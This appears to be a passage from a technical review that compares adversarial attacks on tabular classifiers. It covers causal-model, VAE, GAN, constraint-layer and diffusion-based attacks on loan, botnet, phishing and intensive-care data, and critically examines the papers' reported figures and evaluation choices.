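During the search, LCSA gives each label a weight and feeds the classifier the weighted average of the labels' embeddings. If car has the embedding (0.2, 0.9) and medical has (0.8, 0.1), a blend of 60% car and 40% medical is (0.44, 0.58). As with other blends, a high loss may fall when LCSA rounds the blend to the label with the largest weight. But LCSA checks the rounded record and keeps it only if the classifier is still wrong and the violation score is within the limit.

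The attack doesn't check the distance again after carrying a change through to dependent columns. Its formal definition applies the distance budget to all columns, and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 would rule out any switch of category. But the projection that Zhou and colleagues describe limits only the numerical columns. For categories, it only ensures that the weights are not negative and add up to 1.

The appendix gives no separate limit for categories and doesn't report how many the attack changed. If the code follows the description, LCSA can switch categories freely and exceed the stated budget. CAPGD probably couldn't switch any at the same budget, so part of LCSA's advantage on categorical data, such as the loan data, may come from this extra freedom.

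### Five datasets and fifty settings

Zhou and colleagues used the malware data and the four datasets from the CAPGD study, with the same five kinds of neural network. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five networks, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

| Dataset | Before attack | CAPGD | LCSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| URL (phishing) | 93.4% | 34.8% | 10.0% |
| LCLD (loans) | 67.7% | 19.4% | 11.8% |
| CTU (botnet) | 95.9% | 95.9% | 60.1% |
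| WiDS (intensive care) | 76.5% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Malware | 95.1% | 91.9% | 88.9% |

Across the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets, LCSA alone produced the lowest robust accuracy in 41 of 50 settings and tied for the lowest in four more. All four ties were on CTU, where no attack changed the 95.3% accuracy of TabTransformer or STG. The CTU average combines very different results, since LCSA cut VIME's accuracy to 14.5% and TabNet's to 10.6%, but RLN's only to 84.9%.

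The comparison also favours LCSA because every attack had to stay within the likelihood limit, which the older attacks were not designed to meet. Zhou and colleagues don't say whether they gave CAPGD the datasets' original rules.

The distance budget affects robust accuracy much more than the likelihood limit does. On URL, tightening the likelihood limit γ from the median score to the lowest tenth raised robust accuracy from 10.0% to 14.5%. Tightening the ℓ2 distance budget from 0.5 to 0.1 raised it to 48.2%. With both at their tightest, robust accuracy is 62.1% in the plotted results but 25.4% in the paper's text.

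Zhou and colleagues also removed parts of the attack. The table shows the robust accuracy against each version.

| Version | URL | LCLD | CTU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full LCSA | 10.3% | 11.7% | 58.0% |
| One causal model instead of ten | 14.8% | 16.5% | 63.5% |
| Categories treated as numbers | 18.7% | 21.3% | 68.9% |
| PGD with blended embeddings, no ripple | 23.3% | 31.5% | 93.1% |

Carrying changes through to dependent columns seems to help most on CTU. But the last version, plain PGD, apparently lacks the likelihood penalty as well as this step, so the step may not account for the whole difference.

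An outlier detector gave more independent evidence because it didn't use the causal models. It flagged 10.3% of the loan records from LCSA's successful attacks, compared with 21.3% for CaFA and 49.6% for CAPGD. On CTU, it still flagged 52.9% of the records from LCSA's successful attacks.

LCSA's records also worked on models it can't attack directly. Records made for TabNet cut XGBoost's accuracy on URL from 97.4% to 32.4%, while records from MoEvA2 cut it to 37.1%.

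### Synthetic tables with known equations

The true equations relating the columns of a real table are rarely known, so Zhou and colleagues built four small tables, each with four numerical columns, to measure consistency directly. In the chain table, x1 determines x2, both determine x3, and x3 determines x4. In the collider table, two columns determine a third. In the confounder table, one column determines two others. The cyclic table contains a loop, which LCSA's causal models cannot represent.

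The consistency error is the average amount by which the columns deviate from their true equations. The table gives robust accuracy, then the consistency error, at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

| Synthetic table | CAPGD | LCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 8.3%, 1.59 | 13.9%, 0.14 |
| Collider | 19.5%, 2.28 | 16.2%, 0.11 |
| Confounder | 14.8%, 2.01 | 16.7%, 0.08 |
| Cyclic | 18.7%, 2.15 | 15.3%, 0.64 |

On the chain, CAPGD fooled the classifier more often, but its records were much further from satisfying the equations, so the two accuracies measure different things. A lender that checked the equations would reject most of CAPGD's records, so the classifier's 8.3% accuracy under CAPGD would be a poor measure of the lender's real risk.

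These results are the best evidence for carrying a change through to dependent columns, but they cover only four columns, simple equations and no categorical features. It is also unclear how the models learned the chain. Keeping the strongest 10% of links would leave only one or two in a table of four columns, but the chain has four links. Zhou and colleagues don't say whether they used a different setting here.

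### Missing and reversed links

Zhou and colleagues then deliberately removed links from the learned models. On the confounder, removing 40% of the links raised robust accuracy from 16.7% to 29.5%, so the attack weakened but still usually worked. The chain was more sensitive, because a missing link cuts off every column after it, but the attack stayed strong with up to 20% of the links missing.

Reversing links had a more serious effect. On the confounder, robust accuracy stayed below 35%, but the consistency error rose to 9.2, more than four times CAPGD's error on the same table and over 100 times LCSA's error with the correct links. Zhou and colleagues conclude that LCSA does not need a flawless causal model, but this holds only for fooling the classifier. LCSA does need one to produce consistent records, which is the reason for using a causal model at all. The likelihood limit can't reliably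 detect the problem, because it relies on the same incorrect model.

Reversed links are a realistic concern because ordinary records rarely show which column determines which. For 36-month loans at 1% a month, "instalment = 0.0332 × amount" and "amount = 30.1 × instalment" fit the data equally well, so the table doesn't show which of the two the lender calculates.

LCSA's training objective may also result in a particular link direction for reasons unrelated to cause. It adds up squared errors, and the best prediction for a column without parents is its average, so the column's error equals its variance. The table shows the total error for x1 and x2 in the chain when the noise has a variance of 0.01, excluding link penalties.

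| Units | x1 determines x2 (true) | x2 determines x1 (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.343 | 1.346 |
| x2 divided by 10 | 0.333 | 0.016 |

In the original units, the true direction has the lower error. Dividing x2 by 10, which is only a change of units, makes the false direction look better. If both columns run from 0 to 1, the totals are nearly equal, at about 0.084 and 0.085.

### Checking the original rules

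LCSA's final check doesn't include the rules that came with the five datasets, such as the instalment formula. The published algorithm also has no step that keeps immutable columns fixed, although the appendix lists 19 of them in the loan data. Zhou and colleagues did measure how often the altered records broke an original rule. The table gives these rates for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, averaged over the five networks and before any final repair.

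| Dataset | CAPGD | CaFA | LCSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 25.7% | 23.6% | 4.1% |
| LCLD | 48.9% | 52.1% | 22.6% |
| CTU | 65.7% | 63.2% | 51.5% |
| WiDS | 34.6% | 42.3% | 13.1% |
| Malware | 18.7% | 22.1% | 7.5% |

LCSA broke the rules least often on every dataset, without needing them written down. On URL, counting infeasible records as failures would hardly change its success rate. On the loan data, it succeeded on about 56% of records, and 22.6% broke a rule. If both figures cover the same records, average robust accuracy under the original rules is between 11.8% and 34.4%, depending on how many successful records were infeasible.

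On the CTU botnet data, LCSA succeeded on about 36% of records, but 51.5% broke a rule. Based on the published figures, its successes could all have been infeasible. CTU is the dataset where two long sums must match exactly, and a model that predicts each column with some error is unlikely to make them match.

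## Adversarial records from generative models

LCSA has to learn which columns determine which others. A generative model instead learns how all the columns vary together, then produces new records that resemble the real ones. An attacker can search these records for one that the classifier gets wrong, assuming that any record the model produces will look realistic.

### A variational autoencoder for mixed columns

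A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two neural networks. The encoder turns a record into a list of numbers called the latent vector, and the decoder turns a latent vector back into a record. He and colleagues built a VAE for tables that mix numbers and categories. It processes a record in four steps:

1. The encoder replaces each category with a learned embedding and combines the embeddings with the processed numerical columns.
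2. Shared layers turn the result into a mean μ and a spread σ for each latent number.
3. During training, the latent vector is z = μ + σ · ε, where ε is random noise.
4. The decoder returns a value for each numerical column and a probability for every label of each categorical feature. The most probable label becomes the category.

Training minimises the sum of four terms:

squared error of the numbers + cross-entropy of the categories + β · KL divergence + α · classification loss

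The first two terms reward accurate reconstruction. The KL divergence keeps the latent vectors close to a standard normal distribution, so points between two known records tend to decode to plausible records. For the last term, a small extra network predicts the record's class from its latent vector, which encourages the encoder to keep the classes apart.

Because every output depends on the same latent vector, a small change to that vector can change several columns at once. The table shows the outputs of an invented decoder for 36-month loans at 1% monthly interest as one latent number increases.

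| Latent step | Amount | Instalment | Car / medical | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 332.14 | 0.60 / 0.40 | car |
| 0.1 | 10,200 | 338.79 | 0.55 / 0.45 | car |
| 0.5 | 11,000 | 365.36 | 0.35 / 0.65 | medical |

The instalment changes with the amount, and the purpose switches from one category to another without ever being a mix of categories. This decoder reproduces the instalment formula perfectly, but a trained one would only approximate it and would rarely produce an exactly correct instalment.

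### An embedding without a decoder

In *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal*, Mathov, Levy and colleagues (2020) call an altered record consistent if its combination of values is likely enough among real records of its class. This probability is hard to compute, so they use a learned embedding of the whole record instead, without reconstruction. Training moves the embeddings of records from the same class closer together and those from different classes further apart. A one-layer classifier then predicts the class from the embedding.

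The attack repeats three steps until this network gets the record wrong:

1. It selects the column with the largest gradient, skipping immutable columns and any it has already selected.
2. It adjusts all the selected columns to mislead the network while keeping the record's embedding close to the original one.
3. It moves each value to one that its column permits.

The attack edits the original record directly, so unselected columns keep their exact values. But the last step checks each column separately, so it would accept a person who dies before being born, one of the researchers' own examples of inconsistency, if both years were valid. The embedding may not prevent this either, because it is trained to separate the classes and never sees impossible records during training.

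The table gives results for 500 records per dataset. The Airbnb model predicts prices, so an attack on it succeeds if the predicted logarithm of the price is off by more than 0.75. The last column shows how often the altered records also fooled a boosted-tree model.

| Dataset | Columns | Average changed | Success on own network | Success on boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home loans | 52 | 2.27 | 98.2% | 38.3% |
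| Intensive care | 126 | 3.51 | 94.4% | 27.0% |
| Airbnb listings | 157 | 5.28 | 99.8% | 14.4% |

Selecting columns by their importance to the boosted trees raised the last three figures to 44.3%, 36.3% and 29.8%. Mathov and colleagues conclude that models for tabular data are as vulnerable as those for images. But they did not measure whether the altered columns are still consistent with each other, which they leave to future work, so for datasets with relational constraints these success rates may include infeasible records.

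### Searching the latent space

He and colleagues encode a record, add a change δ to its latent vector, and decode the result. They look for the δ that minimises

λ · max( score of correct class − highest other score, 0 ) + ‖δ‖²

The first term is zero once the classifier misclassifies the decoded record, and the second keeps the latent step small. The search starts at δ = 0 and runs for up to 300 steps.

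The attack has no fixed budget, so the weight λ affects how often it succeeds. Suppose the correct class leads by 3 points and a misclassification requires a latent step of length 2. With λ = 1, the loss is 3 for the unchanged record and 4 for the successful attack, so the attack leaves the record unchanged. In one test on the Adult census data, raising λ from 0.5 to 1 increased the success rate from 52% to 67%. He et al. tried no value above 1, so some of their low success rates may be due to the penalty on the latent step rather than the classifier's robustness.

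The table compares this attack with two versions of PGD on four of the six datasets, using a multilayer perceptron. Each cell gives the success rate, then the share of altered records that a statistical test flagged as outliers.

| Dataset | PGD on the record | PGD in latent space | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 95.8%, 78.2% | 59.2%, 79.4% | 51.0%, 16.5% |
| Phishing | 96.8%, 100% | 93.0%, 77.4% | 98.0%, 17.8% |
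| German credit | 89.5%, 21.3% | 18.1%, 7.4% | 9.4%, 0% |
| Electricity | 62.6%, 0% | 73.2%, 9.3% | 80.2%, 3.0% |

Using a decoder is not enough to keep records typical. On Adult, PGD produced about as many outliers when run in latent space as when run on the original columns, because a large latent step can still produce an unusual record.

The outlier test also favours the new attack, since it measures distance in the same latent space where the attack is designed to keep its steps small. The published formula may also make the test too lenient, because it compares an unsquared distance with a threshold meant for squared distances. With 16 latent dimensions, as on Adult, that threshold is 26.3, whereas the correct limit for an unsquared distance is about 5.1.

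He and colleagues multiply the success rate by the share of non-outliers to get an "in-distribution success rate". For Adult, this gives 51.0% × 83.5% = 42.6%. The calculation assumes that outliers are equally common among successes and failures. Depending on how many successes are outliers, the real rate could be from 34.5% to 51.0%.

### Errors that come before the attack

Encoding and decoding can change a record even when δ is zero. On German credit, which has 1,000 records, the VAE restored 74% of the categories. Each record has 11 categorical features, so on average about three are wrong before the attack begins. On Adult, the VAE restored 98.6%, which leaves an average of about 0.1 wrong categories per record.

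He and colleagues report these reconstruction errors separately but don't subtract the errors' effect from the attack's results. Their success rate counts every decoded record that the classifier gets wrong. If reconstruction alone causes the mistake, the first term of the objective is already zero, so δ stays at zero and the record still counts as a success. On German credit, reconstruction can therefore explain at most the 9.4% in the table. For the other datasets, the success rate is too high to give a useful limit. Decoding every record with δ fixed at zero would measure the effect, but the study doesn't include this test.

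Reconstruction also affects the number of changed columns. On Adult, the attack changed 4.66 of the 12 columns on average. Four columns are numerical, and a decoded number rarely matches the original exactly, so most of the changes may come from those four. Penalizing the size of the changes cut the success rate from 51% to 29% but reduced the average number of changed columns only to 4.55. The published algorithm doesn't freeze immutable columns, so the decoder can alter a person's age.

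### A layer that repairs one column after another

In *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024) measured how often records from generative models break known rules. They tested TVAE, a VAE for tables, and several generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator against a second network that tries to tell generated records from real ones. On the Lending Club data, between 3.9% and 100% of the generated loans broke a rule, depending on the model. On intensive-care data, the range was 78.2% to 99.9%.

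The researchers added a constraint layer that corrects each generated record. The layer goes through the columns in a set order, computes the lowest and highest values each column can take given the columns already processed, and moves any value outside those limits to the nearest allowed value.

Suppose a lender requires at least two open accounts, and a borrower cannot have more open accounts than total accounts. A generator produces a record with one account in total and four open ones. If the layer starts with the total, it combines the two rules to find that the total must be at least 2, and raises it from 1 to 2. It then lowers the open accounts from 4 to 2. Without the combined rule, the total would have stayed at 1, and no number of open accounts would have satisfied both rules.

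If the layer starts with the open accounts instead, it keeps all four and raises the total to four. Both results satisfy the rules, but they describe different borrowers.

The layer accepts linear inequalities between numerical columns, and linear equations if each is written as a pair of inequalities. In principle, it could therefore make the two long sums of packets in the botnet data equal, which CAPGD could not do. The number of combined rules can grow exponentially in the worst case, but Stoian and colleagues saw no such growth with up to 31 rules per dataset.

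The original layer cannot enforce the instalment formula for both 36- and 60-month loans because it doesn't support rules with "or". *Beyond the convexity assumption* (2025) presents a successor that supports them. Most generators still broke such rules with the original layer, and the new layer eliminated the violations. The software package *PiShield* (2024) accepts either linear inequalities or logical formulas.

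### Generating an attack in one pass

Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Generative Models as an Adversarial Attack Strategy for Tabular Machine Learning*, turned TVAE and three GANs into attacks. The generator receives a real record instead of random noise and returns an altered one. Training minimises

generator's usual loss − α · classifier's loss + β · size of the change

Training is slow, but the generator then needs only one pass per record, whereas MoEvA2 runs a new search for each record. Training uses one particular classifier, so a different target may require a new generator.

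Dyrmishi and colleagues tested each attack without the constraint layer, with the layer added only after training, and with it included in training. They extended the layer to handle some if-then rules. The table shows feasible success rates for the strongest generator, a GAN called WGAN. The Heloc dataset contains home-equity credit applications, and FSP describes faults in steel plates.

| Network and dataset | Errors before attack | No layer | Layer after training | Layer in training |
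|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN, URL | 4% | 73% | 73% | 52% |
| RLN, WiDS | 19% | 3% | 7% | 17% |
| RLN, Heloc | 28% | 31% | 93% | 46% |
| RLN, FSP | 24% | 30% | 70% | 73% |
| TabTransformer, Heloc | 28% | 33% | 73% | 95% |

Adding the layer after training raised the success rate in 38 of 48 combinations of generator, network and dataset. Some of these gains mean little, because the higher rate still doesn't exceed the network's error rate before the attack. For example, the layer raised the success rate of another GAN, CTGAN, from 1% to 19% against RLN on WiDS, but RLN already got 19% of those records wrong. The success rate exceeded the original error rate in 9 of the 48 combinations without the layer, 18 with the layer added after training, and 23 with the layer included in training.

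The original error rate is a useful baseline, but isolating reconstruction error would require a generator trained to copy records without trying to fool the classifier. GANs can be poor at copying; in a comparison by He and colleagues, one restored only 11.6% of the categories in the Adult dataset. The penalty on the size of the change should reduce this error, but the study doesn't show how much remains.

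The layer increased WGAN's training time on WiDS from 5.2 to 24.5 minutes, the largest slowdown in the study, but added at most 0.12 seconds to the time needed to generate the records. MoEvA2 still had or tied for the highest success rate in nine of the 12 combinations of network and dataset. The best version of WGAN came second on Heloc and FSP, and on WiDS it never exceeded the original error rate. The study gives its ℓ2 budget as 0.05 in one place and 0.5 in another, so it's unclear how large the successful changes could be.

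### Diffusion models in 2026

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data in many small steps. In numerical columns, the noise is a random amount added to each value, but categorical columns need a different kind, such as randomly replaced or hidden labels. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) ranks the diffusion models TabSyn and TabDiff among the strongest generators for tables. TabSyn runs the diffusion in the latent space of a VAE.

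*NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses an older diffusion model, TabDDPM, to add noise to a real network flow and then remove it step by step. After each removal step, the attack changes some columns along the classifier's gradient, and the next step makes the result more typical again. The attack changes only columns that correlate weakly with the rest, such as the length of the shortest packet in one direction. But these columns can still be subject to exact constraints, since the shortest packet cannot be longer than the average one.

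On the UNSW-NB15 traffic data, PGD reduced a small neural network's accuracy from 89.1% to 16.4%. The diffusion attack reduced accuracy only to 67.5%, but its flows were much closer to real traffic. A detector called Artifact separated PGD's flows from real ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.9996 where 0.5 is chance, but it scored 0.477 against the diffusion attack.

Kumar and colleagues report a success rate of 45.8% for their diffusion attack, compared with 28.5% for PGD, but they measured both after another detector, MANDA, had removed suspicious flows. This filter lowered the network's accuracy under the diffusion attack from 67.5% to 48.3%, presumably because it removed many flows that the network had classified correctly. Without the filter, the diffusion attack's success rate by the same formula is 24.3%.

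Adding and removing noise can change a flow even without the gradient steps. The accuracies after the attack combine both effects, so they don't show how much of the drop comes from the gradient steps.

Other researchers have used a classifier's gradient to steer tabular diffusion models. *Diff-DDoS* (2026) uses this method to create attacks on 5G networks, and *Tabular Diffusion based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) uses it to explain a detector's decisions.

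### Typical records and valid records

In their 2025 review, Dyrmishi and colleagues distinguish between plausible records, which look realistic given the rest of the data, and feasible ones, which obey the rules the data must follow. Generative models mainly learn plausibility. To measure feasibility, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Matching*, used a language model to draft rules from column descriptions and checked the rules against real data. On a dataset of news articles, TabDiff scored 98.1% for reproducing relationships between columns, but only 1.4% of its records satisfied the rules. On credit-card data, almost all of its records satisfied them.

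Their own model, SCTab-Diff, uses the rules to guide how it removes noise. Its average compliance with the rules across six datasets was 82.2%, compared with 81.4% for TabDiff, and its compliance on the news data was only 1.2%. Unlike a constraint layer, which guarantees compliance with the rules it supports, this kind of guidance only encourages it.

Generative models can also leave out records that are unusual but valid. A decoder that gives "car" a probability of 60% and "wedding" 40% always returns "car", the more likely value. Wang and colleagues found that several generators misjudged how often rare regions occur in online-shopping data. Outlier tests have a similar bias, since a calibrated test at the 95% level flags about one genuine record in 20. An attack that searches only typical records may therefore miss a rare loan application that a borrower could submit, and make the classifier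 look safer than it is.
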